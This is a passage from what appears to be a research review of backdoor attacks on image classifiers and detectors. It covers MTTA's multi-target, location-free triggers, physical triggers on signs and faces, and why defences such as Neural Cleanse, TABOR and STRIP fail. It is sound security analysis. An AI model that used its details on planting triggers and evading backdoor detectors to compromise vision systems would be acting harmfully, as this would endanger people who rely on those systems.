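| CIFAR-10 | 7 of 10 | 94.55% | 93.93% | 94.39% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| YouTube Faces | 384 of 1,283 | 99.70% | 99.55% | 99.34% | 96.73% | 99.79% |

One number in the table, the clean accuracy of 98.76% on GTSRB with the 8 × 8 patch, comes from a later revision of the paper, *Defense Against Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks*. The 2022 version gives 100.0%, which is far less believable because the network without a backdoor reached only 98.85%.

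The backdoor lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Each combination of patch size and collection had only one network, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

The table gives one success rate for each network and doesn't break it down by position. This hardly matters for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. If the test patches were spread evenly over all 625 positions and the backdoor always failed at one of them, the success rate would be 99.84% instead of 100.0%. The result for the small patch on YouTube Faces leaves more doubt. That patch has 2,288 possible positions in a 55 × 47 pixel image, so a success rate of 96.73% could mean that the trigger never works at about 75 of them. The failures could just as well come from a few target classes, or from faces whose normal classification is hard to override.

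Harikumar and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 patches on a classifier without a backdoor. It classified 94.54% of the patched pictures correctly, compared with 94.55% without patches, so the patches force the target classes only because of the training. The drop is surprisingly small for opaque patches that can land on the object.

The triggers seem to be easier to learn than the classes, because a trigger is the same small pattern of pixels in every picture, while the images in a class, such as cats, vary a great deal. When Harikumar and colleagues trained on only 20% of the CIFAR-10 data, clean accuracy fell by about ten points, but the 8 × 8 triggers still succeeded 99.94% of the time.

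The fixed patterns are a plausible reason that free placement worked here and not for c-BaN, because the classifier has to generalise only over position. But the two groups also used different networks on CIFAR-10, and Salem and colleagues made all ten classes targets instead of seven. Nobody seems to have compared the two designs under the same conditions.

Harikumar and colleagues made 30% of the classes targets on YouTube Faces, compared with about 70% on the other datasets, because they found it hard to get good clean accuracy on the faces with the higher percentage. They also put triggers on a much smaller share of the training pictures there, 0.2% compared with 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 2% on GTSRB.

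A success rate of 99.79% from so few pictures is surprising, because Doan and colleagues' extended BadNets almost never worked with 200 target classes and a poisoning rate of 10%. The two experiments used different patches and pictures, which may explain some of the gap. The 0.2% figure is also odd. Harikumar and colleagues describe it as a share of each training batch of 128 pictures, which comes to about a quarter of a picture. Either only about one batch in four contained a trigger or the figure is a mistake. Until we know which, the results on faces are weaker evidence for MTTA than those on the two collections of 32 × 32 pictures.

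## Does free placement make attacks in the physical world easier?

MTTA's triggers worked in any part of a stored picture, where a program can set every pixel exactly as the attacker wants. An attacker who has to fool a camera controls much less. Suppose they put a sticker on a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. They apply the sticker by hand, so it won't sit quite where it did in the training pictures. Its position in the camera's frame also depends on where the car is. If the system crops the frame to the sign before classifying it, a slightly misplaced crop moves the sticker again.

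These errors matter if the trigger works in only one position. In the 2020 experiments by Li and colleagues, moving the trigger by two or three pixels made the attack fail more than half the time. If a sign 64 cm wide fills a picture of 32 × 32 pixels, each pixel covers 2 cm, so an attack with the same tolerance would usually fail if the sticker were 4 to 6 cm out of place. Harikumar and colleagues argue that free placement makes a physical attack "extremely easy", since the attacker can put the sticker anywhere.

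### Shifting the picture and the trigger

To test this, Harikumar and colleagues compared MTTA with BadNets and the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, using the 8 × 8 triggers. BadNets used a checkerboard patch in the top right corner. In the input-aware attack, a second neural network makes a new trigger for every picture.

The first test moved the whole picture, including the trigger, up or down and filled the empty rows with white. This imitates a system that crops the sign slightly too high or too low. The second test moved only the trigger, as if the attacker had misplaced the sticker.

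- When the picture moved up, BadNets suffered most. Its patch already touched the top edge, so every row of movement cut a row off the checkerboard. The input-aware attack hardly changed, and MTTA lost a little.
- When the picture moved down, BadNets kept working, because the whole patch stayed inside the picture. The input-aware attack lost far more than MTTA.
- When only the trigger moved up, BadNets "dropped catastrophically" as the patch slid off the top again, while MTTA largely held.
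- When only the trigger moved down, the input-aware attack again lost far more than MTTA.

MTTA's small losses probably have the same cause as BadNets' large ones. An 8 × 8 patch can sit at 25 different heights in a CIFAR-10 picture. If the patches are spread evenly over those heights, moving the picture up by four rows cuts into only the patches at the top four, or 16% of them. Even a patch at the very top keeps half its rows. It is less clear why the input-aware attack withstood one direction and not the other. Moving a trigger made for one particular picture could stop it from matching that picture, but in the first test the two moved together.

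Surprisingly, BadNets still worked when the picture moved down, even though the patch was no longer where it had been in training. Li and colleagues' square failed after a similar move, although it too was still inside the picture. This may be because the BadNets patch is larger and still covers three quarters of its old position after a move of two rows. Random shifts during training could also explain the result.

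BadNets failed in these tests when the edge of the picture cut the patch off. A BadNets patch in the middle would have stayed whole whichever way the picture shifted. The tests show that MTTA tolerates small shifts and that the edge is a poor place for a trigger, but they are weak evidence that MTTA did better than BadNets because of free placement itself.

### Triggers for single pictures and a moving camera

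Harikumar and colleagues also think the input-aware attack is badly suited to a moving camera. A self-driving car takes many pictures of the same sign from slightly different angles and can combine the classifier's predictions. A fixed sticker is in all the pictures, whereas a trigger made for one of them may do nothing in the next. They expect the attack to fail on the combined prediction, so they don't consider it a significant threat.

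They present this as their opinion and didn't test it with a camera. The claim is plausible, if only because an attacker can't print a trigger in advance if its pattern depends on the photograph the car will take. The shift tests only partly support it, since the input-aware attack did better than MTTA when the picture moved up.

### What shifting leaves out

Harikumar and colleagues tested MTTA only on stored images, and they acknowledge that it may be less robust in the physical world. They expect poor conditions to weaken every attack and think MTTA may still outperform the others, but they have not measured this.

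Shifting a trigger leaves its colours, size and shape alone, apart from any rows it cuts off. A camera can change all of them:

- **Light.** Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, darkened the grey pixels of a BadNets trigger, and its success rate fell sharply. Brightening them made little difference. A sticker in the shade might therefore fail where the same sticker in the sun works.
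- **Size.** Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, trained a model with a trigger 50 pixels wide, which succeeded 87% of the time. At 100 pixels it still worked about 70% of the time, but at 10 pixels less than 10%. Their model was an object detector, which finds and labels every object in a picture, but a sticker also looks smaller to a classifier when the camera is further away.
- **Print.** *BadCLIP++* (2026) describes a test with printed patches on more than ten kinds of everyday object, such as apples, dishes and food packages, photographed with two phones. Ordinary printers introduced uneven colours, ragged edges and small errors in size.

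The viewing angle also matters, because a flat sticker looks narrower from the side. These problems aren't specific to MTTA, but they mean that a trigger can work at all 625 positions in a stored picture and still fail on a real sign.

### Printed pictures and real signs

In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues used a Post-it on a real stop sign as the trigger, but they reported only one such example. In the 2021 paper, Li and colleagues printed some CIFAR-10 pictures with the trigger on them and photographed the prints from near and far. The ordinary BadNets attack failed, but the attack worked on every photograph when they randomly mirrored and shrunk the poisoned pictures during training.

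This is the most direct evidence that varied training helps in front of a camera, but it is limited. The paper doesn't report how many photographs were taken, and the attack had one target class. The trigger was also part of the print, so its size and position changed within the photograph but not relative to the cat or the ship. The experiment therefore simulates a change in the camera's position, but not an attacker putting a sticker in the wrong place.

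The varied training can also make a backdoor easier to notice by lowering accuracy on clean images. *BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the attack and compared it with ordinary BadNets on stored pictures of German traffic signs. The rebuilt attack succeeded 90.3% of the time and lowered clean accuracy from 97.5% to 92.2%, while BadNets succeeded 94.8% of the time and lowered it by only 0.1 points. On CIFAR-10, the varied training lowered clean accuracy by less than one point.

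Xu and colleagues' own attack needs no sticker, because the trigger is the angle of the picture. They trained a classifier to output "speed limit 30" for any sign turned by 16 degrees, then photographed real traffic signs with an iPhone. The classifier gave that answer for every photograph at that angle and labelled those at other angles correctly. Again, they don't report how many photographs they took. In their tests on stored pictures, angles close to the chosen one sometimes triggered the backdoor too, so a slightly crooked camera could trigger it by accident.

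### Objects on faces

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, ran a much larger test. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, and in 2,670 of them the volunteer wore one of seven objects. They then trained three kinds of network to recognise the volunteers, with poisoned photographs making up a quarter of the training data. Each model had one trigger and one target person. They repeated the attack with each of the ten people as the target and averaged the success rates:

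| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

A model with no backdoor would score about 10%. Every trigger except the earrings worked well, though white tape was less effective on DenseNet. The earrings scored 85% on DenseNet, but that model recognised only 63% of faces without a trigger, so a customer would probably reject it.

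The tattoos were about as small as the earrings, so size doesn't explain why the earrings did badly. To test whether their position does, Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earring around the picture and trained new models for each position. The attack succeeded less often the further the earring was from the centre of the face. Moving other objects off the face also lowered their success rates, from 99% to 81% for sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana. The networks relied heavily on facial features and very little on the edges of the picture.

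This is the best evidence against the idea that a sticker can go anywhere. Wenger and colleagues trained a separate model for each position, so they didn't test whether a trigger still works after it moves. They found that some positions are hard to learn even when the trigger is always there. But they started from networks already trained on faces and adjusted only the last layers. An attacker who trains the whole network could teach it to detect a trigger near the edges as well, which may be why MTTA didn't have this problem.

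Other results were better for an attacker. Blur, compression and noise did little to stop the sunglasses and bandana from working, even when they noticeably reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary faces. In a smaller test with nine object classes, a yellow smiley sticker succeeded more than 90% of the time once at least 10% of the training pictures were poisoned.

The attacker may not need to photograph anyone for the training data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, call physical attacks labour-intensive, but Wenger and colleagues found that an attacker can save work by digitally pasting sunglasses and bandanas into the training pictures. Real ones then set off the backdoor about as often as pasted ones. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) cites a similar result for a lane-detection system, where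 real traffic cones activated a backdoor trained on edited pictures. An attacker could therefore use software to vary the trigger's position, size and colour in the training pictures and still use a real object in the attack.

Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, tested many more accessories, but pasted them onto stored pictures instead of having people wear them. They trained a separate model for each of 50 sunglasses, hats, bow ties, moustaches and masks, using almost 600,000 pictures from YouTube Faces. The attacks succeeded 99.2% of the time on average, and the weakest succeeded 87.2% of the time. Each model needed only 500 poisoned pictures, less than 0.1% of the training data.

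Raj and colleagues mainly wanted to identify the accessory behind a backdoor. For 74% of the models, their method's top five guesses included the right type and colour. The method searched a different set of accessories from the one used in training, and for 92% of the models it found one that fooled the model more than 80% of the time. An attacker may therefore not need the exact accessory used in training. But about half of the models without a backdoor also had an accessory that worked this well for some person, so some of the apparent tolerance for different accessories may come from ordinary weaknesses of the model.

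Free placement would help an attacker little in this setting, because people wear hats and sunglasses in predictable positions and the pictures in this collection are already aligned so that the faces are in about the same place. Free placement should help more with a sticker on a sign or a parcel, which has no natural position.

### Objects that move around the frame

The problem of position is clearer in object detectors, because their input is a whole scene instead of a cropped object. Liu and colleagues trained one with a BadNets trigger in a fixed place to make it give every object in the picture the same wrong label. The attack succeeded 85.2% of the time with the trigger in that place, but only 4.5% on average over positions throughout the picture. In another experiment, training with two positions instead of one raised the average from 5.9% to between 17% and 47%, depending on which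 two they chose.

For their own attack, Liu and colleagues photographed a real mug from many angles and pasted it into stored pictures at different sizes and positions. They report that this improved the average over positions by 70.81%, presumably in percentage points. This is the same idea as in MTTA, extended to changes in size and viewing angle. However, a pasted mug still lacks the light and shadows of the scene around it.

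### Several targets in front of a camera

MTTA combined several target classes with free placement, but only on stored pictures. In the classifier experiments by Li, Xu, Wenger and Raj and their colleagues, each model had a single target class, although Wenger and colleagues tried ten targets in separate models. None of these tests shows whether a camera would blur the differences between triggers. Such blurring could be a serious problem for MTTA, whose patches of random colours differ only in their details. If a few pixels are lost, a classifier might still detect a trigger but confuse the one for trucks with the one for frogs.

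The closest physical experiment is in *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which also used object detectors. The trigger was a person under an umbrella. It depends on the umbrella's position relative to the person, so the pair can appear anywhere in the frame. Zhao and colleagues recorded nine iPhone videos, totalling about 17,000 frames. In six of them, they varied the light, the viewing angle and the distance, which ranged from 1 to 17 metres. The attack made the detectors label the person as a stop sign in more than 99% of these frames on average, and in 95.7% in the worst case.

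They used the other three videos to test two targets at once. The detector was supposed to label the person as a stop sign and the umbrella as a boat, and it did both in 99.99% of 7,921 frames. This is weaker evidence than the number of frames suggests, because neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical and the three videos show only two people and two umbrellas. In one video, the backdoor in a detector trained to relabel only the person also went off by mistake in 11% of the frames in which the umbrella was in the wrong position.

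The attacker also can't choose between the two targets, because the person always becomes a stop sign and the umbrella always becomes a boat, as in an all-to-X attack. Nobody seems to have published a physical test of MTTA, which would need a separate sticker for each target class, placed at different spots on real objects and photographed under different conditions.

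## Why do detectors that look for one unusual class fail?

When a backdoor has one target, a single small patch sends every picture to that class, while the other classes stay about as hard to reach as in a clean model. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this contrast to detect backdoors. For each class, it estimates the smallest patch that sends every picture there, and it flags a class whose patch is much smaller than the others. With MTTA, seven classes out of ten have a small patch, so a small patch is no longer unusual.

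### Searching for the smallest trigger

The defender has the model and some correctly labelled clean images, but knows neither the trigger nor the target. Neural Cleanse therefore treats each class in turn as a possible target. It puts a trigger on a picture with almost the same formula as Harikumar and colleagues, except that every pixel has its own weight:

x′(i, j) = (1 − m(i, j)) · x(i, j) + m(i, j) · Δ(i, j).

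The pattern Δ is the size of the whole picture, and the weights m, called the mask, again run from 0 to 1. The search can raise the mask anywhere, so the defender doesn't have to guess the trigger's shape or position. Most real triggers cover a pixel completely or not at all, but values in between let the optimisation change the mask in small steps.

For a class t, the search minimises

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

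over the clean images. The first term is large when the classifier f gives class t a low probability. The second contains |m|, the sum of all the mask's values, which serves as the size of the trigger. A fully opaque patch of 4 × 4 pixels has size 16. The constant λ sets how much size matters. If it is too high, the mask shrinks until the trigger stops working, and if it is too low, the trigger works but spreads over the picture. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger still sends more than 99% of the images to class t.

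The smallest pattern that sends every picture to the target class can't be larger than the real trigger, but it can be smaller, because the network may not need every pixel of the trigger. On GTSRB, Wang and colleagues planted a white square of size 16 in the bottom right corner and recovered a trigger of size 14.7 in the same place. On PubFig, a collection of photographs of 65 people, they planted a trigger of size 576 and recovered one of size 171.

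### The anomaly index

The search produces one size per class, and the defender has to decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. An average would be a poor yardstick, since a single extreme value shifts it. Neural Cleanse uses medians instead. It takes the median of the sizes and works out how far each size lies from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The score of each class is then

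anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its size is below the median, since an unusually large size only means that the class is hard to reach.

Three invented models with ten classes show how the index behaves:

| Targets | Recovered sizes | Median | MAD | Index of the smallest |
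|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 60, 62, 65, 66, 68, 70, 71, 73, 75 | 67 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 11, 12, 13, 62, 65, 66, 68, 70, 71, 73 | 65.5 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 7 | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 66, 68, 70 | 14.5 | 3 | 1.0 |

In the first model, the target lies 55 below the median, so its score is 55 / (1.4826 × 4.5) = 8.2. Adding two more targets changes the scores little because the median still lies among the clean classes. All three targets score above 7, so Neural Cleanse finds them all.

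With seven targets, the median trigger size falls among those of the target classes. The smallest trigger is only 4.5 below the median and has an anomaly index of 1.0. The three clean classes are now the outliers, with indices between 11.6 and 12.5, but their triggers are unusually large, and Neural Cleanse flags only unusually small ones. A defender could flag large triggers too, but a clean model may also have one or two classes that need unusually large triggers.

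Detection fails suddenly as the number of targets grows. With four targets of sizes 10 to 13 and clean classes of 65, 66, 68, 70, 71 and 73, the smallest target still scores 5.8. When a fifth target of size 14 replaces the clean class of 65, that score falls to 0.7. The test therefore fails only when targets make up a large share of the classes, which is half in these examples.

The clean sizes in these examples are close together, which makes the targets easier to detect. If the clean classes in the four-target model had sizes 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 and 75, the smallest target would score only 1.4 and go undetected. Targets lower the median and raise the MAD well before they make up half the classes, so in a real model whose clean sizes vary a lot, detection can fail with fewer targets.

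### How many targets Neural Cleanse can handle

Wang and colleagues stated the assumption openly. They expected most classes to be clean, because an attacker who plants many backdoors runs a greater risk of discovery. They also tested what happens when the assumption fails, by giving more and more classes their own trigger, each with distinct colours. The limits they found can be compared with the number of targets in MTTA:

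| Collection | Classes | Most targets that Neural Cleanse could detect | Targets in MTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 3 (30%) | 7 (70%) |
| GTSRB | 43 | 8 (19%) | 30 (70%) |
| YouTube Faces | 1,283 | 375 (29.2%) | 384 (29.9%) |
| PubFig | 65 | 24 (37%) | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | not tested | 7 (70%) |

All four limits are below half, as expected if the clean sizes vary. They also differ a good deal, so the share of targets at which Neural Cleanse stops working is not fixed.

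Even past the limit on GTSRB, the search recovered the correct trigger for every target class, and each of these triggers was smaller than that of any clean class. Only the comparison between classes failed. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender could judge by eye whether the recovered triggers seem planted, which is feasible with 43 traffic signs but less so with 1,283 faces. MTD, the defence by Harikumar and colleagues, tries to use the remaining difference between target and clean classes by testing each class separately.

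### Why all-to-all backdoors escape

An all-to-all backdoor also makes every class a target and defeats Neural Cleanse, but the triggers that Neural Cleanse recovers should all be large, whereas with MTTA most are small.

In the example where one trigger shifts every picture to the next class, a search for a "deer" trigger needs a pattern that sends more than 99% of all pictures to "deer". The planted trigger does this only for cats. The backdoor doesn't help with the other pictures, so moving them to "deer" takes about as large a change as in a clean model. The same is true for each of the other nine classes, so no class stands out.

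Wang and colleagues did not test all-to-all backdoors. The closest case in their paper is a partial backdoor, which works only on pictures from some source classes. They expected their ordinary method to struggle with it. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) supports this expectation. It describes four tests of backdoors that worked for only one source class and one target. The highest anomaly index was 1.80, below the threshold, and the classes ranked most suspicious were 0, 1 and 2, although the real target was 7. The triggers were also invisible, which may have contributed to the failure to detect them.

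As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose a separate search for each pair of source and target classes. They planted a backdoor for one pair in an MNIST model and found it this way. The method ought to work for all-to-all backdoors too, since they make only ten of the 90 pairs in a ten-class model easy, and those ten should stand out. It wouldn't help against MTTA, where each of seven targets is easy to reach from the nine other classes, which makes 63 of the 90 pairs easy, the same 70% as before.

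Searching every pair of classes would be slow. On YouTube Faces, one search took 14.6 seconds on average, and all 1,283 searches took 5.2 hours. At the same speed, all the pairs would take about nine months. Wang and colleagues think that searching groups of classes first could greatly reduce this time, but they left that for later work.

### The test against MTTA

Harikumar and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse against their own attack, using one clean and two backdoored models for each of the four collections. Its F1 score was 0.0 on all four, both for recognising backdoored models and for naming the target classes. Neural Cleanse therefore flagged none of the eight backdoored models. It also flagged all four clean ones, so it did worse than guessing.

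The random colours and size of MTTA's triggers can't explain why detectors miss them. Neural Cleanse found all the squares of random colours that Wang and colleagues tested on MNIST, GTSRB, YouTube Faces and PubFig. On GTSRB, it found single triggers up to 14 × 14 pixels, while MTTA's larger patch is only 8 × 8.

On MNIST and GTSRB, MTTA had far more targets than the limits Wang and colleagues had measured for Neural Cleanse three years earlier, which is enough to explain why Neural Cleanse missed the backdoors. The same is probably true of CIFAR-10. The explanation is less certain for YouTube Faces, where MTTA had 384 targets, only nine more than Neural Cleanse had been able to handle. But the two groups used different networks, so the limit may have been lower in the later test. Neural Cleanse may have missed all 384 because targets tend to have similar sizes and so similar indices, and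 when one index falls below 2, the others are likely to follow.

But a large number of targets can't explain why Neural Cleanse flagged the clean models, which have no targets. In the original paper, the clean models for MNIST, GTSRB and YouTube Faces all scored below 2.

### Why clean models get flagged

The threshold itself is one possible cause. If the sizes in a clean model follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them lie more than two standard deviations below the middle. Because Neural Cleanse checks every class, it would flag at least one in about a fifth of clean models with ten classes, about 63% of those with 43, and practically all of those with 1,283. Real sizes needn't follow a normal distribution, and Wang and colleagues' clean models did better than this. Yet in their YouTube Faces model with a single target, Neural Cleanse flagged 23 clean classes along with the right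 one, not far from the 29 that a normal distribution predicts. It correctly judged that the model had a backdoor, but its F1 score for naming the target class would be only 2/25, or 0.08.

A clean class can also have a small trigger. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes recovered triggers that work almost perfectly for classes without a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, one of them looked like an airplane and made the model answer "airplane", which is a reasonable answer. Harikumar and colleagues found that their earlier detector, STS, which also searches for triggers, flagged a clean CIFAR-10 model. They concluded that a large network can have a trigger that works on most pictures even if nobody planted one.

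According to *Pick your Poison*, the search also sometimes gets stuck on a poor solution and misses even the simple patches it was designed to find. The results depend heavily on the settings, and papers use the name Neural Cleanse for rather different searches. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which still uses the method to test a new attack, keeps the weight on trigger size fixed at 0.02 and adds a term that favours smooth masks. Wang and colleagues adjusted the weight during the search and had no such term. Harikumar and colleagues' main text gives the threshold of 2.0 but no other settings.

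Calibration may therefore partly explain the zeros, but a different threshold would not have helped. On each collection, the clean model scored above 2 and the two backdoored ones did not, so any threshold low enough to catch a backdoored model would also flag the clean one. If the test was unfair to Neural Cleanse, the problem must be in the search. Testing it on the same networks with a single fixed trigger would have settled this. If Neural Cleanse had found that backdoor and not flagged the clean model, its failure on MTTA would clearly be due to MTTA.

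### Three targets in three colour channels

*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Ni and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that comes closer to the limit of what Neural Cleanse can handle. It hides a faint signal in the red, green or blue channel of a picture, and each channel has its own target class. This gives three targets out of ten classes, which is the most that Wang and colleagues could detect on MNIST. The attack succeeded between 91% and 95% of the time on average.

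Neural Cleanse correctly reported a backdoor on ten classes from Tiny ImageNet, though it flagged classes 0, 2 and 7 when the real targets were 0, 1 and 2. It missed the backdoor on CIFAR-10, where the highest index was 1.65, although a clean model scored lower, at 1.32. Xue and colleagues count even the Tiny ImageNet result as a success for the attack, because the recovered triggers looked nothing like the real ones and one target stayed hidden. That seems generous to the attack, since a buyer who only wants to know whether to trust the model would have received the right answer.

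A comparison in the same paper suggests that the three targets don't explain the mixed results, since Neural Cleanse did better with three targets than with one. The second version of the attack has only one target class, and its trigger works only when all three channels carry the signal. Neural Cleanse missed that version on both collections, with indices of 0.81 and 1.52.

The kind of trigger is a more likely reason. Neural Cleanse looks for one fixed pattern in one fixed place. The hidden signal goes into whichever image blocks suit it best, which differ from picture to picture, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it. We can learn little about MTTA from these results, because its patches are the kind of trigger that Neural Cleanse can represent.

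### When every class is a target

Salem and colleagues tested Random Backdoor, BaN and c-BaN with every class as a target. Neural Cleanse classed all the backdoored models as clean on all three image datasets, and several had a lower anomaly index than the clean model. If every class has a small trigger, no clean class is left for comparison, and the trigger sizes may well be more alike than in a clean model.

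Salem and colleagues also tried ABS, which examines the network's neurons instead of comparing trigger sizes. It raises the activity of individual neurons and looks for one that pushes the answer towards a particular class whatever the picture shows. The published version supported only CIFAR-10, and there it found none of the backdoors. They explain both this failure and Neural Cleanse's by saying that their triggers vary in pattern and position and that every class is a target. They did not test these two reasons separately, and the second applies less obviously to ABS, which doesn't need an unusual class the way Neural Cleanse does.

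In MNTD, the defender trains many small models, some clean and some with backdoors, and then trains another classifier, the meta-classifier, to tell the two kinds apart. The meta-classifier takes a whole model as input and returns a score without identifying a target class. A high score means the model probably has a backdoor.

Salem and colleagues trained 50 meta-classifiers on 200 such models. The average score was 67.1 for backdoors with a fixed trigger, but only 3.1 for Random Backdoor, 0.5 for BaN and 1.5 for c-BaN. Detection depends on whether the score passes a threshold, however, and at the default one, 98% of the meta-classifiers still recognised Random Backdoor, 74% recognised BaN and 98% recognised c-BaN. Salem and colleagues don't say alongside these figures how often the meta-classifiers flagged clean models, so it is hard to know how good they are.

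To get past MNTD, Salem and colleagues had to train c-BaN against a meta-classifier of their own. Only one of the 50 then recognised the backdoor, and the attack lost less than one percentage point in success rate and clean accuracy. Their claim that the attacks bypass MNTD therefore holds only if the attacker prepares for it, which is a reasonable concern because MNTD is public. Still, the first result suggests that a detector that doesn't depend on one class standing out can notice a model with many targets.

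### What free placement adds

The large number of targets helps MTTA escape detection, but being able to place the trigger anywhere probably doesn't help it escape Neural Cleanse.

A trigger that works in any position also works wherever the search places it, so the search should, if anything, be easier than with a patch that works only in one corner. The recovered trigger is still no larger than the patch. In practice, the mask might start growing in several places at once and take a long time to settle on one, but the penalty on size discourages this, and there is no evidence that it happens.

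Wang and colleagues planted nine identical white squares for a single target in a GTSRB model, one in each corner, one at each edge and one in the middle. Each worked more than 90% of the time. One run of Neural Cleanse found only one of the nine, which makes the backdoor harder to remove but is enough to detect it. The experiment supports the argument but doesn't prove it, because it tested only nine of the 841 positions that a square of this size could occupy.

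The experiments in MTTA's main text and those by Salem and colleagues don't separate the effect of having several targets from the effect of a trigger that works from any position. Harikumar and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse only on models with both properties. Salem and colleagues trained models with one target and several trigger positions, but tested the detectors only on models with many targets. Separating the effects would require testing two more models, one with a single target and a trigger that works from any position, the other with seven targets and fixed trigger positions. The way the anomaly index is calculated suggests that Neural Cleanse would catch the first and miss the second.

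The ability to place a trigger anywhere may matter more for detectors that assume something about its position, and for those that inspect images instead of models.

### TABOR and GangSweep

Some later detectors improve the search but still look for an outlier. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that Neural Cleanse often failed when the trigger's size, shape or position varied from one model to the next. Neural Cleanse also flagged a clean model trained on GTSRB as backdoored. The false triggers it recovered were often very large, scattered over the picture or on top of the main object.

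TABOR adds penalties for all of these. The last one is based on the assumption that the attacker puts a simple shape in a corner so that it doesn't cover anything important. If the trigger is in a corner, the classifier should recognise the picture correctly once the trigger is removed, and TABOR favours triggers that pass this check. A fixed trigger in the middle of the picture would break the assumption, but a location-free trigger doesn't, because it also works in a corner.

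Guo and colleagues also planted two backdoors with different targets in one model. TABOR found both, on GTSRB and on 50 classes from ImageNet, without false alarms. On ImageNet, Neural Cleanse reported three backdoors, all wrong. Its result on GTSRB is unclear, because the paper reports in the text that it missed the backdoors and in a figure caption that it detected them with some false positives.

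However, two targets are about 4% or 5% of the classes in these collections, and TABOR still bases its decision on the MAD test. It applies the test to a score that reflects the trigger's size, compactness and effectiveness, instead of size alone. Guo and colleagues show that this score separates planted triggers from accidental ones more clearly. But if seven classes out of ten have a good score, the median lies among those seven, whatever the score measures. A better search makes the target classes look more alike, which doesn't help a test that flags only classes that differ from the majority.

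Harikumar and colleagues argue that GangSweep (2020), which they describe as a slightly more general Neural Cleanse, has the same difficulty. It trains a generator to produce the whole range of triggers that work for a class, while Neural Cleanse recovers only one. This should help if a class has several triggers, as in M-to-N. But GangSweep then assumes that planted triggers look very different from the other patterns it recovers, and they argue that this comparison fails when many classes are targets. Their argument fits Neural Cleanse's results but remains a prediction for GangSweep, which they didn't run against MTTA because they thought it unreasonable to train a generator on the 20 to 128 recovered triggers they had for each collection.

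## Why do checks on incoming images fail?

A defender can also leave the model alone and inspect each incoming picture. This seems well suited to detecting MTTA, because checking one picture doesn't depend on how many classes are targets. If a picture of a cat contains the truck trigger, the check only has to detect that something other than the cat determines the model's answer.

### How STRIP works

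Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, exploit the trigger's own strength. An ordinary trigger overrides everything else in the picture, so if a defender disturbs the picture heavily and the model still gives the same answer with confidence, a trigger is probably responsible. For each incoming picture, STRIP does the following:

1. It draws N clean pictures at random from a small trusted set and blends each with a copy of the incoming picture, like a double exposure.
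2. It runs the N blends through the model and records the class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on.
3. It computes the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. This is 0 when the model is certain and 3.32 when it finds ten classes equally likely.
4. It averages the N entropies and flags the picture if the average is at or below a threshold.

The defender has no pictures with the trigger, so they must set the threshold using clean ones. Gao and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the entropies of clean pictures and put the threshold at its first percentile, which should falsely flag 1% of them. In one of their CIFAR-10 models, the average entropy of clean pictures was 0.97 and the threshold was 0.28.

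With invented probabilities and only three blends, the calculation for a cat looks like this:

| Blended with | Cat with truck trigger | Entropy | Cat without trigger | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | truck 0.99, cat 0.01 | 0.08 | cat 0.5, ship 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Horse | truck 0.99, horse 0.01 | 0.08 | horse 0.5, cat 0.25, dog 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Frog | truck 0.99, frog 0.01 | 0.08 | cat 0.9, frog 0.1 | 0.47 |
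| Average | | 0.08 | | 0.99 |

STRIP flags the first cat, which is below 0.28, and passes the second.

Gao and colleagues explain the method by how the model's labels change across blends. In their example, a clean 8 blended with four other digits gets different labels, while an 8 with the trigger is always labeled 7. But the formula measures the uncertainty of each prediction separately and doesn't compare labels across blends. If a model gave a different label for every blend, each with high confidence, the score would be close to 0 and the image would look suspicious. The method works because predictions for blended images are usually uncertain.

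Using several target classes didn't defeat STRIP on its own. Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers in one CIFAR-10 model, one for each class, and each worked 100% of the time. With the threshold set to flag 0.5% of clean pictures, STRIP caught every picture with a trigger for most target classes and missed 0.1% for the worst, "airplane". It also caught pictures whose trigger was a faint Hello Kitty image spread over the whole picture.

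### What blending does to the trigger

Harikumar and colleagues argue that STRIP needs the trigger to lie away from the main object, because otherwise the blending damages it too much.

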